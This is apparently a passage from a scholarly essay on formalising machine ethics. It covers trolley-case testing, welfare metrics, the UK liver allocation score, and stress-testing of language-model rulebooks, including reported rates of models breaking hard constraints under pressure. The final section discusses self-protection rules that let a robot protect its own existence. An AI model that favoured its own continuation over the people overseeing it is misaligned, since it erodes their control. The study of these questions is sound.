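Hooker and Kim do not write out such facts, and leave the programmer to judge what an agent can rationally believe about a world where everyone lies for convenience. This avoids an implausible premise like B3, but gives an auditor less to examine. A later paper, *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021), explicitly separates ethical principles from facts. A principle generates a "test proposition" for each plan, and observation or machine learning must then establish whether the proposition is true.

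Facts are often easier to check than intuitions, but describing the action still requires moral judgement. Olson points out that someone could describe a murder as destroying a collection of cells, and the test might then permit it. Choosing the proper description probably takes the kind of intuition that the method was meant to avoid.

A correctly derived formula can also mean something its author didn't intend. In another of Olson's examples, Karli decides never to help anyone, to have more time for leisure. Everyone needs help at some point to stay alive, so in a world where nobody helped, Karli would be dead and could not will anything. Her maxim is therefore impermissible, and Olson concludes that she must help somebody. But Olson defines an action as obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for that purpose is impermissible. This definition keeps the purpose the same, so the formula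 means that Karli must help somebody in order to have time for leisure.

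## Testing rules on edge cases

A correct proof can still derive a duty that nobody would accept, such as Karli's duty to help others in order to have time for leisure. People can find such results by running the rules on test cases, which are scenarios where they have already decided the right answer. Almost any sensible ruleset handles everyday situations, so testers look for edge cases, where a small change in the facts might change the right answer.

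### Where test cases come from

Philosophers have devised many dilemmas and argued about them for decades. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, say that these cases have no truly right answer but help to identify the factors behind a decision. This makes them awkward to use as tests. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) points out that moral theories can give different answers to the same dilemmas, so a tester who marks a program right or wrong also takes sides between theories. Rule writers also know the famous cases and probably had them in mind when they wrote the rules.

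To test boundary values, the tester tries values just below, exactly on and just above a rule's threshold. The curtain robot's user rated sleepwear at 0.8, exactly her threshold for being dressed. If the program requires at least 0.8, she counts as dressed when she is in her pyjamas and the robot opens the curtains, but if it requires more than 0.8, she counts as undressed.

Formal versions of the doctrine of double effect can disagree when an act's good and bad consequences are equal. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) treats an act as impermissible if its bad consequences are greater than its good ones. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) require the good to exceed the bad by more than some positive amount. If an act would save one person and kill another, the first condition allows it and the second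 forbids it. A test with five lives against one would not reveal the difference unless the required margin was large.

A tester can also write a pair of cases that differ in a single feature. If the recommendation changes, that feature caused the change. If it stays the same when people think it should change, the rules are missing something. The substitution test, which replaces one being with another, uses pairs like this.

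Systematic variation tries many combinations of values. In the flood ruleset, for example, a tester can vary the number of residents in each wing, using the wide reading, where failing to rescue people harms them. With 40 people in the east wing and nobody in the west, the adviser correctly recommends a trip to the east wing. Staying would harm the 40, so F1 forbids it and the exception in F3 allows a risk to the vehicle. A trip to the empty west wing would also harm them, while a trip to the east wing harms nobody.

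If there is one resident in the west wing, F1 forbids all three options, as in the original flood, even though the vehicle could save 40 people. A tester who had tried only floods with one occupied wing would have approved the ruleset.

### The switch and the footbridge

The best-known pair of cases in ethics comes from the trolley problem. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander is on a bridge over the track, next to a heavy man. Pushing the man off would kill him but stop the trolley and save the five.

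According to *Metaethical Perspectives*, most people in empirical studies say they would act only in the switch case. A program that only counts deaths cannot reproduce that pattern, since acting costs one life and saves five in both cases. The programmer has to encode another feature, and candidates include intention, using a person as a means, and physical contact.

Intention is hard to use because the modeller has to decide what the agent intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's formula forbids an act if the agent intends any bad effect, but either bystander could claim to intend only the rescue, and would be delighted if the one person survived. If the modeller accepts that claim, intention is the same in both cases. If the modeller says that people intend whatever their plans require, intention differs between the cases, but only because the plan on the bridge uses the man as a means.

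Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program tests whether a harm is a means to the good effect. It finds the individuals involved in the bad effect, removes every statement that mentions them from the description of the situation, and checks whether the good effect still happens. In the switch case, with the one person removed, the trolley still turns onto the side track and the five survive, so the death is a side effect. In the footbridge case, removing the man leaves nothing to stop the trolley and the five die, so the harm to him is a means. If five lives outweigh one by the required margin, the doctrine permits the switch and forbids the push.

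The formula in the paper does not quite match this description. Taken literally, it keeps the statements that mention the man and deletes all the others. The surrounding text makes the intention clear, but a programmer who copied the formula would build the wrong test.

The paper acknowledges that even the intended test gives the wrong answer when the same person suffers the harm and receives the benefit. Suppose a carer bruises a resident while lifting her into the vehicle that takes her to safety. If the program removes the resident from the description, it can no longer conclude that she reaches safety, so it classes the bruise as a means to her rescue and forbids the lift.

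*A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) applies a different test to the switch case, checking whether any of the bystander's goals would fail if the person on the side track survived. None would, so on the paper's first reading the bystander does not treat that person as a means. A second, broader reading can count more people as means. The same test gives an awkward answer in the footbridge case if the model records only whether the man lives or dies, because he could survive the collision and still stop the trolley. The modeller has to record the collision itself as something that happens to him.

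Physical contact is the third candidate, and the original pair of cases cannot rule it out because the bystander on the bridge both uses the man as a means and pushes him. *MoCa* (2023), a study of moral judgement in people and language models, treats these as separate factors. People generally find harm more acceptable as a side effect than as a means, and less acceptable when it involves personal force. Two more cases test each factor separately. In one, the bystander pulls a lever that drops the man through a trapdoor into the trolley's path. In the other, the side track is empty, but the bystander can reach the switch only by shoving past a man, who then falls to his death.

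| Case | Harm is a means | Physical force | Rule against using people as means | Rule against killing by force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | No | No | Permits | Permits |
| Footbridge | Yes | Yes | Forbids | Forbids |
| Trapdoor | Yes | No | Forbids | Permits |
| Shove on the way to the switch | No | Yes | Permits | Forbids |

Both rules pass the original pair of cases, so only the added cases show which rule the program contains. If people object less to the trapdoor than to the push, the author also has to decide whether physical force matters morally. The author can add it to the rules, or conclude that using a lever makes a killing no better and set that intuition aside.

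Bonnemains and colleagues encoded the footbridge case under three moral frameworks. The utilitarian one permitted the push. The deontological one ruled it out, but only because the team had entered the push as a "bad" decision, so this result doesn't test the rule itself. The doctrine of double effect ruled out both options, leaving nothing to recommend, as on the wide reading of the flood rules. Pushing uses a death as a means, and doing nothing allows five deaths, which are out of proportion to the one life it saves.

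In their second example, the verdict depends on a technical choice about how to compare a whole set of harms with a whole set of benefits. A military drone can destroy a missile launcher that threatens an ammunition factory, or block a missile that is heading for a supply shed near civilians. If it attacks the launcher, civilians suffer, but the factory is safe, the mission succeeds and the drone is undamaged. The team assumed that the harm to civilians was proportionate to saving the factory but not to keeping the drone intact. They found that the attack passes if each harm must be proportionate to at least one benefit, but fails if each benefit must have a harm proportionate to it.

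Varying one effect exposes a fault in the second method. The attack would pass if the factory's safety were the only benefit, but it fails when an undamaged drone is added as a further benefit.

### Two lies and two changed facts

*Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* applies this kind of variation to whole moral theories. In the Sartre story described earlier, Pablo lies to his captors twice. He first says his comrade Ramon is in Madrid, then that Ramon is in the cemetery, where they find and kill him.

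Two variants change only the facts. In the first, the captors believe the Madrid story and go there to search, which gives Pablo time to escape. In the second, the person asking is a friend of Pablo's, "not a murderer by nature", who has a private motive to kill Ramon. Pablo tells him that Ramon is in the cemetery.

| Theory | Original story: "Madrid" | Original story: "cemetery" | Friend: "cemetery" |
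|---|---|---|---|
| Kant: never lie, never enable a killing | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Constant: lying is allowed if the hearer does not deserve the truth | Permits | Permits | Forbids |
| Constant: lying is allowed if the truth would be worse | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Expected utility | Permits | Permits | Not reported |
| Actual utility | Permits | Forbids | Not reported |

These verdicts on the original story apply to each lie separately and rest on the assumption that Pablo cannot stay silent. Under that assumption, the Kantian theory forbids everything he could say because, as far as he knows, an honest answer would enable a killing. Silence would break neither of the theory's two maxims.

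The paper presents the Madrid variant as a case where theories that had agreed now give different verdicts. Both of Constant's versions permit either lie, but expected utility now favours only "Madrid". The changed fact cannot be the cause, because it concerns what the captors would really believe. Expected utility depends on what Pablo thinks they would believe, and in the original story he already thought they would believe him. The program gives a killing −4 and an injury −3. Naming Madrid and then escaping was the only decision that Pablo expected to harm nobody, and the program had already selected it. The theories therefore already gave different verdicts in the original story, once the program compared complete decisions.

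In the friend variant, the researchers deleted the statement that the hearer is a murderer, and this change made Constant's two versions, which had agreed, disagree about the lie. But the friend wants to kill Ramon, and the paper describes Constant's exception as covering murderous intent, so by that description the friend does not deserve the truth either. The program does not capture this because its predicate describes what kind of person the hearer is, not what he intends to do. A tester could mistake the disagreement for a deep difference between two theories when a better predicate might remove it.

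### Rulebooks for language models

Companies that build language models also write long rulebooks for them in ordinary English. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and both companies use these documents in training and evaluation. No solver can search such a text directly for conflicts, so researchers have looked for conflicts in the models' behaviour.

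Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, began with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had three language models write requests that set the two values in a pair against each other. In one request, a user with a board meeting in half an hour wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. The models also wrote two slanted versions of each request, one favouring each value. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, from which the team selected a more varied set of 300,000.

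Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and an automatic step scored every answer on it. Disagreement was the standard deviation of the scores on whichever of the two values divided the models more. The threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, the standard deviation when six models score 0 and six score 3. At least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most models diverged in more than 70,000.

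Disagreement can point to a faulty rule because models trained on the same clear instruction should learn similar behaviour. If the instruction is ambiguous or contradicts another, training can lead the models to behave differently. To test this, the team gave three language models the Model Spec and asked them to judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. An answer failed if most of the judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

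| 1,000 scenarios from each group | All five models pass | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

The last column matters most because if five models try very different answers and all of them fail, there may be no answer that satisfies the document. All five failed 4.6 times as often when the OpenAI models disagreed strongly as in random scenarios. In a separate comparison by level of disagreement, the rate rose from 0.7% to 9.7%. One recurring conflict was between "assume best intentions" and the restrictions on dangerous information. When a request might come from a legitimate researcher, both helping and refusing can break a rule.

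Some disagreements revealed gaps in the document. When asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested safer ways to protect oneself and others offered no alternative, but every answer passed because the document had no guidance on which was better.

These figures are not estimates of how often the rules fail in ordinary use, because the team designed the requests to be difficult. The judging is also a weakness, since pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers, and one judge, OpenAI's o3, was also one of the five models under test. When a model planned a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, o3 passed the plan because it contained no falsehoods, and Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because it left out established science. Zhang and colleagues treat such disagreements as a sign that the document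 needs clearer wording. That is plausible here, but it also means that these judges cannot settle whether an answer complies.

Later papers differ on how reliably disagreement between models reveals problems in a specification. *Mind the Gap* (2026) repeats the claim that it is a strong predictor. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, object that models may disagree because of differences in their training or ability, and that a real contradiction stays hidden if they all happen to resolve it the same way. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) adds that models from one family share biases, so their agreement does not show that a text is clear.

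*BMMS* (2026) provides evidence for the first half of the objection. It tested models on the hard constraints in OpenAI's Model Spec. GPT-4o violated 41.5% of them, and the newer GPT-5.5 violated 31.7%. Two Claude models, which Anthropic had not built to follow that document, violated 22.0% and 23.2% under the same pressure. If one model obeys a rule that another breaks, the rule is at least possible to obey, so some of the failures come from the models rather than the rules.

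Xie and colleagues therefore examined the text of the August 2026 version of the Model Spec. They split it into 405 rules, grouped related rules that have the same level of authority, and asked Claude Opus 5 to look for conflicts. The model had to describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules applied, and argue that nothing else in the document resolved the conflict. It reported 13 conflicts, and two human reviewers confirmed five. Without those requirements, the same model reported 221 conflicts, of which the reviewers confirmed three.

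In one confirmed case, a developer's software requests only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". One rule requires the model to translate without comment, and another requires it to point out false premises. In another case, a user wants a fictional monologue in favour of slavery. The model must state clearly that such violations of human rights are wrong, but also take part in creative work without imposing a view.

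A third case fits the paper's definition less well. A mother describes putting her child at risk and says, "Tell me I'm not a bad mom." One rule allows the model to be polite to avoid worsening worries about self-image, and another forbids flattery. The first rule only permits politeness, so a model that withholds the reassurance obeys both. The wording still needs fixing because the document allows and forbids the same reply. OpenAI's developers responded positively to all five reports and began internal discussions.

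### What a passed test proves

If an author repairs the rules after every failed case, the rules will eventually pass every case. That proves little, because the author chose the repairs to produce those results. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their test for means is "far from perfect" but consider it good enough to simulate the scenarios that psychologists had already used. The case of the bruised resident shows what can happen outside those scenarios.

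Even a small ruleset with ten yes-or-no features allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so 20 test cases cover about 2% of them. A rule with 20 exceptions could match all 20 verdicts and be wrong almost everywhere else. Fresh cases are better evidence, especially if other people write them and record their verdicts before anyone runs the program. A tester can count how many new exceptions the rules need for each batch of fresh cases. If the number does not fall, the author is probably recording individual verdicts without having found the principle behind them.

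New test cases written by people who share the author's outlook will have the same blind spots. They can show that the rules match the group's intuitions, but those intuitions may be wrong. In the trolley problem, for example, the group would be wrong to distinguish between pulling a lever and pushing a person only because pushing feels worse.

### Can any list of rules be complete?

Some philosophers think the exceptions will never run out. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell argued that if people reduced their moral outlook to a set of rules and applied them mechanically, they would sooner or later meet a case where the result struck them as wrong, even if they had not changed their minds. He thought no formula could capture what a good person understands.

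Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, gave a different argument, most fully in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). A moral principle seems to be a claim that some feature always counts the same way, for example that having borrowed a book is always a reason to return it. But if you learn that the lender stole the book from a library, you may have no reason at all to return it to the lender. A feature that usually counts in favour of an act, such as pleasure, can even count against one, as when a torturer's pleasure makes the torture worse. Bonnemains and colleagues had the same problem when they had to label decisions as good or bad, and they observe that people would probably judge reporting a criminal differently from reporting someone in 1945.

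If features behave like this, giving each one a fixed weight will fail. The ethics calculator had already run into this problem with pleasure, so sadistic pleasure was moved to its list of harms. Dancy concluded that moral judgement does not depend on a supply of principles.

In *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), the philosopher John Horty replied that this conclusion does not follow. In his version of default logic, one rule can stop another from applying. An author can write "if you borrowed something, return it to the lender" and "if the lender stole it, the first rule does not apply". Both rules are general and the list is finite, yet borrowing something is a reason to return it in one case and not in the other. When a feature that usually counts for an act counts against it instead, the author needs a more specific rule, such as one that counts pleasure in another's suffering against an act.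 A particularist might object that the reason is then a different, more complex feature, but the program gives the right answer either way.

Another reply is to build the exceptions into the principle without listing them. Under Pekka Väyrynen's hedged principles, roughly, a feature counts against an act provided that whatever normally explains its moral force is present. For instance, breaking a promise is wrong provided the promise has whatever makes promises binding, and a promise made at gunpoint may not have it. This gives people a finite principle with no exceptions. But a program cannot apply it until somebody defines "whatever makes promises binding", and that definition may need exceptions of its own.

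These replies refute the claim that shifting reasons make rules impossible. For any fixed set of yes-or-no features, an author could in principle list a verdict for every combination, however the features interact. McDowell's objection still stands because it is about whether any fixed set of features is enough. Horty's logic can apply the exception for stolen books once an author has written it, but someone first has to notice that theft matters. Feng and colleagues' experts had the same difficulty when their repairs required new events and measures.

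How serious this is depends on the task. MedEthEx had only 18 possible cases on its scale, so people could examine every one, though the scale itself might have left something out. There is no such limit on the cases that a rulebook for a general-purpose language model must cover. Its writers leave much to the model's interpretation, which avoids mechanical application, but the judges' disagreements over the Model Spec show that different models interpret the same words differently.

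Dennis and Fisher accept that, without an agreed theory of morality, programs that reason from ethical features can at best choose the right outcome most of the time. An emergency coordinator using such a program must therefore be able to record a fact that the rules have no predicate for, and to reject the recommendation because of it.

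## Welfare and harm as measured quantities

Rule F2 of the flood ruleset tells the adviser to recommend the permitted option with the most total welfare. If the authors keep the narrow reading of harm, on which only acts harm people, and move F4 ahead of F3, both trips are permitted and F2 has to choose. To apply it, the authors need a welfare metric, and "maximise total welfare" leaves them seven things to settle:

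- What welfare is. Philosophers variously identify it with pleasant experience, with getting what one wants, and with a list of goods such as health and friendship.
- The unit, such as a life, a year of life or a point on a happiness scale.
- The zero point, at which being alive is neither good nor bad for someone.
- The time horizon, after which effects no longer count.
- Comparison between beings, or whether a year or a point counts equally for everyone.
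- Aggregation, or whether to add, to average, or to look first at whoever is worst off.
- Uncertainty, or whether to multiply outcomes by their probabilities or give bad ones extra weight.

The west wing has three residents, who can each expect to live two more years, and the east wing has one, who can expect to live ten more. Staying saves none of them.

| Metric | West | East | F2 recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
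| Lives saved | 3 | 1 | West |
| Life-years | 6 | 10 | East |
| Life-years, with a quality weight of 0.5 on the east resident | 6 | 5 | West |
| Life-years within the next five years | 6 | 5 | West |
| Life-years, with a 50% chance of reaching the east wing | 6 | 5 | West |
| Average life-years per survivor | 2 | 10 | East |

The zero point can also change which wing wins. With a quality weight of 0.7, the east resident's ten years count as 7 and the east wing wins. But if the authors count only quality above 0.4, the east wing scores 10 × 0.3 = 3 and the west wing wins with 6 × 0.6 = 3.6. Comparing only the worst-off resident gives a tie, because either trip leaves somebody with no further years. The average per survivor can't be calculated for staying, since there are no survivors to divide by.

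An auditor can work out where the recommendation changes. The east wing scores higher on life-years until the quality weight or the chance of getting there falls below 0.6, if only one of them changes. Varying one number at a time can miss a reversal, though. A quality weight of 0.8 leaves the east wing ahead by 8 to 6, and a 70% chance of getting there leaves it ahead by 7 to 6, but together they reduce its score to 5.6, below the other wing's 6.

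### Comparing one person's gain with another's

The weight of 0.5 might express a judgement that illness halves the value of the east resident's years, or it might be an accident of units. Suppose the residents rate their own prospects, and she uses a scale from 0 to 5 while the others use one from 0 to 10. Her numbers describe her preferences as well as a scale from 0 to 10 would, but they are half the size, so the total now favours the west wing.

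In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can combine people's rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking and also meet four modest conditions. The rule must work for any set of individual rankings, follow a unanimous preference, order any two options using only people's rankings of those two, and give nobody the power to dictate the result. Amartya Sen showed in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that the impossibility remains even if people supply numbers for the strength of their preferences, as long as nobody can compare one person's numbers with another's. Allowing such comparisons makes it possible to avoid the impossibility, and the kind of comparison needed depends on the rule.

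For example, two evacuees, Ann and Ben, share a room at the shelter. High heating gives Ann a welfare of 3 and Ben one of 8, while low heating gives each of them 5.

| Change to the numbers | Total (high v. low) | Worst-off (high v. low) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 v. 10: high | 3 v. 5: low |
| Halve Ben's numbers | 7 v. 7.5: low | 3 v. 2.5: high |
| Add 10 to Ann's numbers | 21 v. 20: high | 8 v. 5: high |
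| Write 6 for every 5 | 11 v. 12: low | 3 v. 6: low |

Adding 10 to Ann's numbers raises both totals equally, so the total still favours high heating. Using a total requires comparing Ann's gains with Ben's, but not knowing which of them is better off. The worst-off rule depends only on who is better off, so it gives the same answer when everyone's numbers change in the same way and keep their order, but it can't be used if nobody can say whether Ann's level is below Ben's.

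When every option contains the same people, ranking options by average welfare requires the same welfare comparisons as ranking them by total welfare. When the number of people differs, ranking by average requires comparable levels as well as comparable gains, and ranking by total also requires a meaningful zero. For example, two people at 5 have a total of 10, which is lower than the total of 12 for three people at 4. Subtracting 3 from everyone's number changes the totals to 4 and 3 and reverses their order, but the smaller group has the higher average both times.

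The ethics calculator's author later proposed a pain scale on which each level counts ten times as much as the one below, with a year at level 7 equal to a death. If two people have the same pain but one rates it 6 and the other 7, the program gives the second person's pain ten times the weight. Counting years instead avoids this problem, but only because someone has decided that a year counts equally for everyone, a moral decision that cannot be derived from the data.

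### Populations of different sizes

The flood involves the same four residents whatever the coordinator does. Longer-term choices, such as whether to defend a town from floods for the next century or move it, affect who will be born. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proved in 1989 that some attractive principles for such choices are incompatible, building on Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In plain terms, the premises are:

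1. Adding people whose lives are worth living, without affecting anyone else, does not make an outcome worse.
2. If two outcomes contain the same number of people, one with more total welfare, shared equally, is better than one with less, shared unequally.
3. A huge population with lives barely worth living is not better than a smaller one with excellent lives.
4. Any two outcomes can be compared, and the ranking is consistent. If B is at least as good as A, and C is better than B, then C is better than A.

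Let A contain 1,000 people, each with a welfare of 100. B contains the same people at the same welfare, plus 999,000 people with a welfare of 1, so by premise 1 it is at least as good as A. C also contains a million people, each with a welfare of 1.1. Its total welfare is 1,100,000 against B's 1,099,000, and everyone has an equal share, so by premise 2 it is better than B. Premise 4 then implies that C is better than A, which contradicts premise 3.

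A metric that gives every outcome a single number automatically satisfies premise 4, so it must violate one of the others. Total welfare violates premise 3, and Parfit called the result the Repugnant Conclusion. Average welfare violates premise 1, since the average falls from 100 in A to about 1.1 in B. Many people object more strongly that average welfare can favour creating one person who suffers over creating many people with good lives. In a population of 100 people at 100, adding one person at −10 lowers the average to 98.9, while adding 100 people at 90 lowers it to 95.

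An auditor who finds one of these implications has not necessarily found a mistake, because any repair will produce a different unwelcome result. It is more useful to ask which premise the authors chose to give up, and whether they knew they were doing so. Some philosophers and economists would give up premise 3. Stéphane Zuber and colleagues argued in 2021 that implying the Repugnant Conclusion should not by itself disqualify a theory.

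### Worse off than what?

Harm also needs a point of comparison. An act might harm a person if it leaves her worse off than she was before, than she would otherwise have been, or than some default. These definitions give different results in two cases. In a failed rescue, the vehicle could have reached a resident, but the coordinator stays and the resident drowns. In a pre-empted injury, the vehicle hits a resident and breaks her leg a second before a falling beam would have broken it just as badly.

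| Point of comparison | Failed rescue | Pre-empted injury |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Harm | Harm |
| Otherwise | Harm | No harm |
| A default, with a test of causation | Depends on the default | Harm, if the default is an unbroken leg |

When a driver breaks a leg that would have broken anyway, comparing the victim's welfare before and after gives the plausible answer that the driver did harm. But the same comparison implies that a nurse harms a dying patient by slowing his decline, because he is worse off after the treatment than before. Comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened implies that the driver did no harm.

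In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern combine a default with a definition of causation. An act harms someone if it meets two conditions, and a third defines "strict harm":

- H1: The outcome is worse for her than a default level of welfare.
- H2: The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.
- H3 (for strict harm): The alternative would not have led to an outcome even worse than the actual one.

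The test of causation can hold some facts as they actually were while changing the act. The beam did not break the resident's leg. With that fact held fixed, her leg would be intact if the vehicle had not hit her, so the vehicle caused the injury. The paper's own example is Batman, who dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. The heart attack harmed him, although he would have died anyway.

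Whether a failed rescue counts as harm has to depend on the default. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern compare two people whom Batman fails to benefit, a friend he might have given his golf clubs and a waiter he doesn't tip. The causal structure is the same in both cases. But an American waiter depends on tips and can expect one, so not tipping harms him, while the friend had no reason to expect the clubs. The paper gives no general recipe for choosing a default. It presents disagreement about the default as a strength of the definition, because the definition shows where the dispute lies.

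In the flood ruleset, a default of being alive gives the wide reading of harm, and a default of drowning gives the narrow one. But a default of drowning would also clear a driver who ran over and killed a resident on the way, because death leaves the resident no worse off than the default. Under a single default for everyone in the flood, the rules cannot both clear the coordinator and condemn the driver. The paper allows defaults to vary with the context, but someone would then have to specify what each person may expect in each situation.

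The verdict also depends on which options the model includes. In one of the paper's cases, a car steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob, to avoid a worse collision with a stationary car. If the model includes only hitting the fence and doing nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, so the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob says he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. If the model also includes alerting him, and Bob is right, the car strictly harmed him, which an auditor who accepted the manufacturer's list of options would miss.

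*Counterfactual harm*, which measures harm against a default action instead of a default level of welfare, objects that Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's account is too permissive, because an act can cause a bad outcome without being harmful and a modeller is largely free to choose which facts to hold fixed. This is a real weakness, but they point out in reply that using a default action has one too. Suppose a doctor prescribes the standard medicine and the patient has a rare reaction far worse than the illness. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor did not harm the patient, which seems wrong.

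Neither account settles how to add up harms to different people. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern discuss how to measure harm in a companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022). They argue that multiplying each person's harm by its probability and summing the results is not always appropriate.

### Scoring the option of doing nothing

The ethics calculator needed a similar baseline. Its first version gave doing nothing a value of zero and scored every other option against that. The author wanted to avoid counting the same difference twice, so saving a life counted in favour of acting, but the death did not also count against doing nothing.

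Double counting can reverse a recommendation. In the pharmacy example, with the higher weight for property rights, breaking in for the drug had a net value of −25, so doing nothing scored higher. If the program also counted the lost 10% chance of saving a life against doing nothing, that option would score −100 and the recommendation would be to break in.

In January 2024 the author removed opposites from the lists of ways to build and destroy value, so that each effect appears in only one list, and gave doing nothing its own score. If a death counts as a loss and a rescue no longer counts as a gain, doing nothing scores −1,000, the weight of a life. Breaking in scores −900 for the remaining 90% risk of death and −125 for the violated property rights and the broken door, or −1,025 in total. The difference is still 25, so the ranking is the same as in the first version.

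The change does matter if a program compares a score with a fixed limit. Suppose the program rejects any option that destroys more than 500 units of value. Both options pass under the first method, and doing nothing will always pass. Under the revised method both fail, so the program has no option it can recommend, as with the flood adviser under the wide reading of harm.

### The UK's liver score

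NHS Blood and Transplant, which manages organ donation in the UK, has used a welfare metric to allocate livers since 20 March 2018. Its national scheme for livers from donors declared dead by brain-death criteria ranks most of the compatible adults by a Transplant Benefit Score. The score is a patient's expected survival over five years with a particular donor's liver, minus their expected survival over five years on the waiting list. In *National Liver Offering Scheme*, NHS Blood and Transplant says it expected the scheme to increase the life-years gained from donated livers and reduce deaths on the list.

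Before 2018, donor livers in the United Kingdom went to hospitals by region, and each hospital chose among its own patients by need. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe simulations of three national rules. The first used expected survival on the waiting list, the second used expected survival after a transplant, and the third used the difference between them. The first rule favours a patient with six months to live even if a transplant would add little. The second favours the patient who would live longest after a transplant, even if she would live almost as long without one. The third avoids both problems, but its result depends on how far ahead survival is predicted.

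The five-year limit can reverse a ranking, as it did in the flood. Suppose a younger patient would live 2.5 years without a transplant and 30 with one, while an older patient would live nine months without and 10 years with. The younger patient would gain 27.5 years and the older one 9.25. If only the first five years count, the gains are 2.5 and 4.25 years, so the older patient ranks first.

PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response by seven patient groups to an official review of the scheme, says that the designers chose five years because they lacked longer-term data. The groups argue that this underestimates the benefit to younger people, and they quote a modelling study which found that the score gives priority to older patients. That study used records from 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh, along with some synthetic data:

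| Median prediction | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Days of survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Days of survival after a transplant, within five years | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Five years is about 1,826 days, so predicted survival after a transplant is close to the maximum for both groups, and the score leaves out the decades younger patients might live beyond that. Almost all the gap therefore comes from predicted survival without a transplant. Yet standard measures of liver disease severity did not differ between the two groups. The researchers cautioned that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data might make the predictions inaccurate. A longer horizon would not correct an error in how soon the model predicts older patients will die.

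The score also leaves out quality of life. It subtracts the time a patient would survive on the waiting list, so years of illness lower her score as much as healthy years would. PSC Support includes the account of a patient who waited more than three years and by the second year could do little but nap on the sofa. Weighting years by quality of life would raise such a patient's score. But quality of life is difficult to measure across different liver diseases, as the groups acknowledge, and a weight that helps these patients could lower the priority of people whose disabilities would remain after a transplant.

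The scheme's monitoring committee also worried about how few livers the scheme was offering patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, a liver cancer. In November 2019 the Liver Advisory Group agreed to review their access, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* paper on updating the score. NHS Blood and Transplant later adjusted the algorithm, but in 2025 the patient groups were still asking whether the adjustment had worked.

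The main defence of the scheme is that fewer people died waiting. NHS Blood and Transplant compared the 27 months before and after the change. The share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within three months of joining the list fell from 5% to 3%. Mortality fell in every age group and for every type of patient except those with this liver cancer. The patient groups accept that fewer people died on the list and that the scheme never aimed to equalise waiting times. A comparison of two periods cannot exclude other causes, but the result is important evidence for the scheme. It does not resolve the complaint about younger patients, because short-term deaths on the list are a different quantity from life-years gained over a lifetime.

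Patients and doctors also had trouble seeing how the score worked. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) called for transparency. The patient groups wanted an independent review of the calculation because the weight of each factor was unclear to them.

The review's draft recommendations go beyond changing the weights. According to PSC Support's *NLOS* statement of September 2025, they include a score based on need, with measures of quality of life, and a single system that covers cancer and the rarer conditions that the present score excludes. The calculation would no longer use unadjusted age, and patients could appeal against their priority. A score based on need would change what the scheme maximises, so the new version could produce fewer life-years and still meet its own goal.

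Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished its review and that implementation would follow. Ian Rowe, one of the two people leading that work, co-wrote the 2023 letter about implausible output. The announcement gave no date for a new score, and in July 2026 NHS Blood and Transplant still described the Transplant Benefit Score as the one in use.

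## Self-interest written into the rules

A welfare metric also depends on whose gains and losses it counts, and authors can decide this without noticing. A ruleset can favour the system that runs it, the operator who owns or provides the system, the user it advises, or its own author.

### Four interests and how they get in

The system's interest usually enters through a self-protection rule, like Asimov's third law. Robin Murphy and David Woods proposed a more limited one for real robots in 2009. According to Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI*, their rule is that a robot should have enough autonomy to protect its own existence, but only if this allows a smooth transfer of control and doesn't conflict with their other two laws. Those laws require people to meet the highest legal and professional standards when they deploy a robot, and require the robot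 to respond to people according to their roles.

A duty to keep a service running can favour the operator. In the body-sensor example, such a duty overrode the patient's reduced consent. The engineer who defended the duty may have been thinking of the patient's safety, but a company that only wanted to keep collecting her data could have used the same rule and argument.

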